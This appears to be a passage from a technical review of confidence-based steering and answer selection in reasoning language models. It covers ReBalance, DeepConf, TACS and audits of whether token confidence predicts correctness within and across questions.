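Because ReBalance mostly encourages commitment, it could make a model try fewer approaches. With ReBalance, the smallest model used words of reflection such as "wait" about two-thirds less often. To check whether the models lost ability, Li and colleagues measured Pass@20, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 20 attempts. Across four models and three sets of competition problems, Pass@20 was the same with and without ReBalance in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, the smallest model on AIME 2025, it rose from 43.3% to 46.7%, a difference of one problem. The steered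 responses were 13% to 35% shorter.

ReBalance therefore didn't make whole problems unsolvable for the models. But Pass@20 can miss a large loss of reliability. If steering cut a model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 20%, the model would still solve it at least once in 20 attempts 98.8% of the time. On AIME, the averages over 16 runs went up, which rules out a general loss of this kind. Together, the two measures suggest that ReBalance makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve but does little to help it solve new ones. Pass@20 also doesn't measure how varied a model's methods are, so a model that used the same method 20 times could get a perfect score.

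Training may do more than steering to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a training method meant to reduce premature confidence and compares it with standard GRPO. On a test set of hard mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 32.2% to 35.1% with one attempt per problem and from 59.1% to 61.3% with 512. The new model did about as well with eight attempts as the standard one did with 16. A gain that persists at 512 attempts is better evidence of wider exploration than an unchanged Pass@20. But the models and problems differ from those in the ReBalance tests, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

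Li and colleagues also tested creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Overall quality scores barely changed in three models (from 52.7 to 52.8 in QwQ, for example) and rose from 42.6 to 50.5 in Qwen3-14B. Some individual scores fell, including QwQ's scores for following instructions (from 13.6 to 12.6) and creativity (from 8.1 to 7.9). The scores have no margins of error, so small changes in either direction mean little.

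The test is useful evidence that steering does not noticeably damage ordinary prose, but it is weaker evidence about exploration, because the judge scored writing quality rather than the variety among several attempts at the same task. The two R1-Distill models also wrote poorly before steering, scoring 15.0 and 22.9, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Later steering methods

Li and colleagues released their code in March 2026, and other groups have since worked on parts of the problem. Yuan and colleagues' *Think Less, Locally* used ReBalance's overthinking rule to choose training examples. Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, also steered at the boundaries between steps, but used position instead of confidence. They argue that methods that only push a model away from bad behaviour can overcorrect, and that steering needs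 a definition of where the model should be.

To find that place, they give the model 300 MATH problems with the correct answers and ask for concise solutions. They compare the hidden states from these solutions with those from ordinary reasoning, after compressing both to between 10 and 16 numbers. The concise states cluster together, and eight flat boundaries enclose most of them. During generation, the method leaves a state alone if it lies inside this region. If it lies outside, the method moves it to the nearest point on the boundary:

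$$z^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert z - y \rVert^2$$

$z$ is the compressed state and $\mathcal{H}$ is the region. For example, in two dimensions, if the only boundary requires the first coordinate to be at most 1, a state at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2). The method adds only this change, −2 along the first dimension, to the full hidden state, which preserves information outside the compressed dimensions. ReBalance, by contrast, adjusts the hidden state at almost every step, even when nothing is wrong.

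Hou and colleagues report that token use fell by 11.8% to 52.8% and accuracy rose by up to 12.1% across six sets of questions and four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Wrong responses were also further from the region than right ones. But their labels have a weakness similar to ReBalance's. The concise examples come from the final write-up of a known answer, so the region may partly reflect the style of a finished solution, and hard problems could require reasoning outside it.

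*VERS* (2026), which steers models by editing explanations of their internal activations, offers a useful check on the usual trade-off. Its tests include SEAL and DEER, two of ReBalance's competitors:

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 16.4% | 1.06 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | 1.62 |
| DEER | 37.6% | 2.94 |

In this comparison, the more tokens a method saved, the more accuracy it lost, although SEAL's loss was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison did not include ReBalance, so the claim that it both saves tokens and improves accuracy still rests mainly on the tests by Li and colleagues.

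The best trade-off also depends on whether wrong answers can be detected. In one *VERS* test, a program checks each answer, and the system gets up to two attempts with the shortening method and then two with the normal model. DEER needed 9,083 tokens per accepted answer and SEAL needed 11,084, and both solved 96.25% of the problems. Aggressive shortening can use fewer tokens overall when wrong answers are easy to detect, even if it causes more of them, but a method that protects accuracy is worth the extra tokens when nobody can check the answer.

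## What token confidence predicts when it is tested directly

When nobody can check an answer, confidence would be most useful if it showed which answers are right. The results of methods such as DEER or ReBalance can't show whether it does, because they also depend on how each method uses confidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore left the models' responses unchanged and tested their confidence scores directly against the correct answers.

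### Two kinds of prediction

Confidence might identify which questions a model is likely to get right, or which of several responses to the same question are right. Zhou and colleagues call these cross-question and within-question prediction. A system can use cross-question prediction to decide how much computing time to give a question, but it needs within-question prediction to choose between responses.

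They measure within-question prediction by the AUROC for each question $q$. If a random right response scores $S_q^+$ and a random wrong one scores $S_q^-$, and ties count half, this is

$$A_q = \Pr(S_q^{+} > S_q^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_q^{+} = S_q^{-})$$

They average this over all questions that have both right and wrong responses. For cross-question prediction, let $\bar{S}_q$ be the average score of the responses to question $q$ and $r_q$ the share that are right. The C-index is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average score:

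$$C = \Pr(\bar{S}_q > \bar{S}_{q'} \mid r_q > r_{q'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\bar{S}_q = \bar{S}_{q'} \mid r_q > r_{q'})$$

As with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

A score can have a high AUROC when responses to different questions are pooled, yet do no better than chance within each question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times, and all ten responses score 1. It gets the hard question right once, and all ten responses score 0. Pooling the responses gives ten right and ten wrong ones, or 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. The right response scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. The score perfectly separates the easy question from the hard one, but all responses to the same question tie, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5 and the score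 can't help choose an answer.

### Results for five models

Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two of Google's Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times. For every response, they averaged four measures of confidence over all tokens: self-certainty, negative entropy, the logarithm of the highest probability, and the logit gap, which is the difference between the raw scores of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens.

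| Model | Logit gap, within questions | Logit gap, across questions | Highest probability, within questions | Highest probability, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |
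| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Self-certainty gave almost the same results as the logit gap, and entropy gave almost the same results as the highest probability. For every model, all four measures predicted better across questions than within them. Within questions, all four were near chance for GPT-OSS-20B, and entropy and the highest probability were near or below chance for every model except Gemma 4 E4B.

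Part of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easy to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues removed these questions, the average C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and it was no longer statistically clear that it exceeded the within-question AUROC. For Gemma 4 26B, the within-question AUROC was higher. When the highest probability was used as the confidence measure instead, the average C-index was still clearly above the within-question AUROC, at 0.606 against 0.528.

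Pooling responses across questions hides how weak the signal is within a single question. About 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong response came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 for the logit gap mostly reflects differences between questions. A study that reports only a pooled AUROC of 0.8 may therefore have found a good measure of question difficulty that is of little help in choosing among answers to the same question.

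The logit gap may do better than the highest probability because it still varies when the model is almost certain. Suppose the leading token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 while the twentieth token's falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The logarithm of the highest probability changes by only 0.01, but the logit gap between the two tokens rises from 13.8 to 20.7. An average of the highest probability therefore depends mostly on the few uncertain tokens, and many of those reflect a choice of wording.

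### What this means for ReBalance

When Zhou and colleagues average the logarithm of the highest probability, their ranking of responses is the same as the one ReBalance's formula for stepwise confidence would give if it treated each response as one step. In both Qwen3 models, a right response was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence by this measure. A high average is therefore no evidence that either model is on its way to the right answer.

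The cross-question figures also support the earlier concern that fixed thresholds make ReBalance push harder towards commitment on difficult questions.

ReBalance's signal may still be useful despite the audit's results. ReBalance reacts to the confidence of single steps and to changes between them, which an average over thousands of tokens can hide. Zhou and colleagues also did not test confidence variance, or whether confidence detects overthinking or premature commitment. ReBalance might work better with the logit gap, which takes almost no extra computation.

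### Digits, symbols and the ends of words

Confidence also depends on what kind of text the model is writing. Zhou and colleagues sorted all the tokens by the characters they contain. The table converts their averages to the scale that ReBalance uses:

| Type of token | Share of all tokens | Highest probability (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 42% | 0.77 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 23% | 0.89 |
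| Mathematical symbols and variables | 20% | 0.93 |
| Digits | 15% | 0.98 |

The mix of words, symbols and digits in a step can change stepwise confidence even if the quality of the reasoning stays the same. At these averages, a step made of 80% words and 20% digits would have a confidence of 0.81, while one made of 20% words, 40% symbols and 40% digits would have 0.91. That gap is larger than any difference in ReBalance's table of reasoning modes. A model that moves from planning to calculation may therefore appear to be committing to an answer.

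Confidence also depends on a token's position within a word. In words that the model writes as two tokens, the geometric mean was 0.80 for the first token and 0.98 for the second, because the beginning of a word usually determines its end.

When Zhou and colleagues left out predictable tokens, either the later parts of words or the digits, the average within-question AUROC rose by less than 0.01 on every measure. Giving the four types of token equal weight improved the ranking of questions more, raising Qwen3-8B's C-index from 0.767 to 0.807, but within questions it added at most 0.023 in any model.

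Stock phrases may also influence confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option in multiple-choice questions. Confidence in the answer tended to be higher after reasoning that contained "maybe" or "perhaps", although Li and colleagues found low confidence in steps with "maybe". Confidence in a final choice and confidence in the reasoning text can evidently move in opposite directions.

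To test for cause and effect, Ozaki and colleagues told models to avoid the phrases most associated with high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of seven models, but it also fell in five of the seven when they told the models to use those phrases. Some of the effect may therefore come from the change in instructions.

### Difficulty appears early and correctness late

Zhou and colleagues next measured the logit gap in different parts of each response:

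| Part of the response | C-index across questions | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens were nearly as informative about difficulty as the whole response, but they contained no information about whether that response would be right. The within-question signal was strongest in the last 5% of the response, where the AUROC reached 0.651. Removing the final answer's tokens from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.628, so the signal did not depend only on the answer itself. The highest probability was also more informative near the end, with an AUROC of 0.585 for the last 1,000 tokens and 0.528 for the whole response. The exception was Gemma 4 26B, whose logit gap was less informative at the end than over the whole response.

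*InfoDensity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for entropy. In all five models and four datasets, right responses ended with lower average entropy than wrong ones. This is a difference between averages, and it may be too small to show whether a single response is right. The same applies to the confidence spike that Nagle and colleagues found where an answer first appears.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It used how uncertainty changes over a response to predict correctness in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was up to 0.807 using the whole response and 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. If these figures pool responses to different questions, difficulty could explain them, and they would fit the finding that difficulty shows early. They would contradict that finding only if they compared responses to the same question.

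A steering controller has to act while the model is still reasoning, but for most of that time, average confidence contains more information about the question than about how well the current attempt is going.

### DeepConf: filtering responses by confidence

The best-known use of confidence to choose between complete responses is DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in August 2025. It builds on majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. DeepConf has three steps:

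1. It averages self-certainty over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. A response's score is its lowest window, the average of its lowest tenth of windows, or the average of its last 2,048 tokens.
2. It keeps the responses with the highest scores, either the top 10% or the top 90%.
3. The remaining responses vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its score.

DeepConf can also save tokens during generation. The model first writes 16 complete responses, and DeepConf uses their confidence to set a threshold. It then cuts off any later response as soon as confidence over a window of tokens falls below that threshold, and it stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the vote weight.

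Fu and colleagues tested this with 512 responses per question. The table shows results for the version that scores the end of each response and keeps the highest-scoring 10%. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses.

| Model and problems | One response | Majority vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
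| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The 99.9% result is a gain over majority voting of about one problem out of 30. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which reduces the noise from sampling responses but not the noise from having so few problems. The large gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is about four problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the version that abandons weak responses early used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting and reached 97.9% accuracy.

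Almost all of the gain came from filtering. When all responses voted, weighted by average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of an ordinary majority vote. Zhou and colleagues show why with an example in which four responses give the same wrong answer, each with a score of 1, and one gives the right answer with a score of 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Keeping only the top response would give the right answer. Filtering can therefore make more use of a good signal, but it also does more damage when a model is confidently wrong, a problem that Fu and colleagues name as a key limitation.

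### A method that uses both kinds of information

Zhou and colleagues turned their findings into a method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS). It uses early confidence to decide how many responses to generate and late confidence to weight the votes. A response counts as confident if its average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens exceeds a threshold, which is set for each model using separate problems. The model keeps answering until it has 32 confident responses or 256 in total, so hard questions usually get more responses.

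All the responses then count in the vote, including the less confident ones. TACS ranks them by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and weights each vote by its rank. If three responses with the same wrong answer rank 1, 2 and 3 and two with the right answer rank 4 and 5, the right answer wins by 9 to 6, although it would lose an unweighted vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 responses |
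|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| DeepConf, top 10%, stopping early | 76.89% | 17.6% |
| DeepConf, top 90%, stopping early | 79.00% | 55.5% |
| TACS sampling with an ordinary majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| TACS | 79.54% | 17.6% |

TACS was more accurate than a majority vote of 256 responses and used less than a fifth of the tokens. But most of that reduction has little to do with confidence, because extra responses add little accuracy on these questions. An ordinary vote of 32 responses was only 0.44 points worse than a vote of 256. Interpolating between the results for 32 and 128 responses suggests that an ordinary vote over a fixed number of responses would reach about 78.4% with as many tokens as TACS used. An ordinary vote over the responses TACS sampled reached the same accuracy. Choosing the number of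 responses by early confidence therefore seems to have helped little here, even though it correctly gave harder questions more responses.

The late signal contributed more. Weighting the votes raised average accuracy by 1.1 points without extra sampling. The benefit depended on the model, as the within-question results would suggest. Compared with a majority vote of 256 responses, TACS scored 2.1 points higher with Qwen3-32B, 1.7 higher with Gemma 4 E4B, 0.9 higher with Qwen3-8B, the same with GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.5 lower with Gemma 4 26B.

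### Confidence or length?

Another audit suggests that some of the within-question signal is really a measure of length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested DeepConf's lowest-window score on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models in the ReBalance tests. The model wrote 16 responses to each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. These are the within-question AUROCs:

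| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length (shorter ranks higher) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shortest response worked at least as well as preferring the most confident one, and confidence had no predictive value beyond length. A longer response has more chances to contain a low value, as with the lowest step confidence. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't prevent this because confidence drifts slowly.

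Mallappa confirmed this within single MATH500 responses. As the measured part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the confidence values, which removes the slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same drift but no other structure, the drop was 1.10, so drift alone can explain the decline.

Stopping low-confidence responses early didn't help either. With half the full compute on MATH500, the best confidence rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while generating fewer responses reached 90.0%. These results come from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers. DeepConf's largest gains were on harder problems with larger models, where response length may matter less. But Zhou and colleagues' within-question figures are not adjusted for length, so they may overstate what confidence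 adds.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested voting with fewer responses, eight per question. The study used eight models, counting the thinking and non-thinking modes of two Qwen3 models separately. It weighted votes by six kinds of signal, including token entropy and length, and by a learned combination of all six. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset beat an ordinary majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the majority vote only 1.5% of the time.

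This doesn't contradict the gain from TACS, which usually had at least 32 votes to weight and used only the end of each response. Althoubi also didn't test filtering. But the study found a reason why voting may be hard to improve in reasoning models. When Qwen3-32B was thinking, two wrong answers to the same MATH500 problem matched 49% of the time, compared with 30% when it was not, so a single wrong answer could collect more votes.

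### Does confidence depend on the argument?

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether confidence measures the quality of reasoning. If it does, breaking the links between steps should make confidence much worse at choosing answers. The tests used three models and five sets of questions. Each model wrote ten responses per question, and one was chosen by its confidence score. Kim and Kim then recalculated the scores with the sentences shuffled, with earlier steps hidden from the model, or with a much smaller model doing the scoring.

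With the reasoning disrupted, selecting answers by confidence often worked almost as well as before, which suggests that the scores mainly reflect how natural each sentence is on its own. How much worse it worked is uncertain because the paper's text and tables give different figures. Zhou and colleagues found that for several models, confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to begin with. In such cases, disrupting the reasoning can't make selection much worse. The result is therefore better evidence against using confidence to judge an argument than for the idea that confidence measures how natural each sentence is.

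### The case for steering and how to test it

Token confidence could still be useful for steering in ReBalance even if it doesn't predict which answers are right. Steering arguably only needs to detect a state of reasoning, such as hesitation, which can occur on the way to a right or wrong answer. Mallappa provides some support for this. On MATH500, confidence at words such as "Wait" fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the response's average and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong responses.

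The defender can also cite ReBalance's published gains, since a direct measurement of a method's benefit is stronger evidence than an indirect argument about its signal.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. ReBalance has to identify unnecessary hesitation, and ARBOR found that in about half of one model's switches, the model abandoned an idea that could not work. The measured gains also don't show whether the timing of the pushes matters.

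To test whether ReBalance's rule finds overthinking, researchers could cut unsteered responses at every step and collect trial answers, as Guan and colleagues did. They could then compare steps the rule labels as overthinking with other steps at similar positions in responses to the same question. If the label is right, further reasoning should improve accuracy less after the labelled steps than after the others. To test the underthinking label, they could make the model continue after it finishes with high, steady confidence, and see whether it corrects more mistakes than when it continues after other endings.

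A second experiment would test the steering itself. Researchers would record the pushes from ReBalance runs and replay them in new responses, with the same steering vector and a token limit high enough for nearly all responses to finish:

| Source of the pushes | Information that the pushes contain |
|---|---|
| The response's own confidence, as in ReBalance | The question's difficulty and the state of this response |
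| A recording from another response to the same question | The question's difficulty |
| A recording from a response to a different question | Only the usual sizes and order of the pushes |

If ReBalance outperformed recordings from both the same question and other questions, its confidence signal would contain useful information about the current line of reasoning. If it outperformed only the recordings from other questions, the useful information would be difficulty, which a controller could estimate once from the first 1,000 tokens. If all three performed the same, the gains would come from the steering vector and the usual pattern of pushes, and ReBalance would not need to measure confidence during generation.
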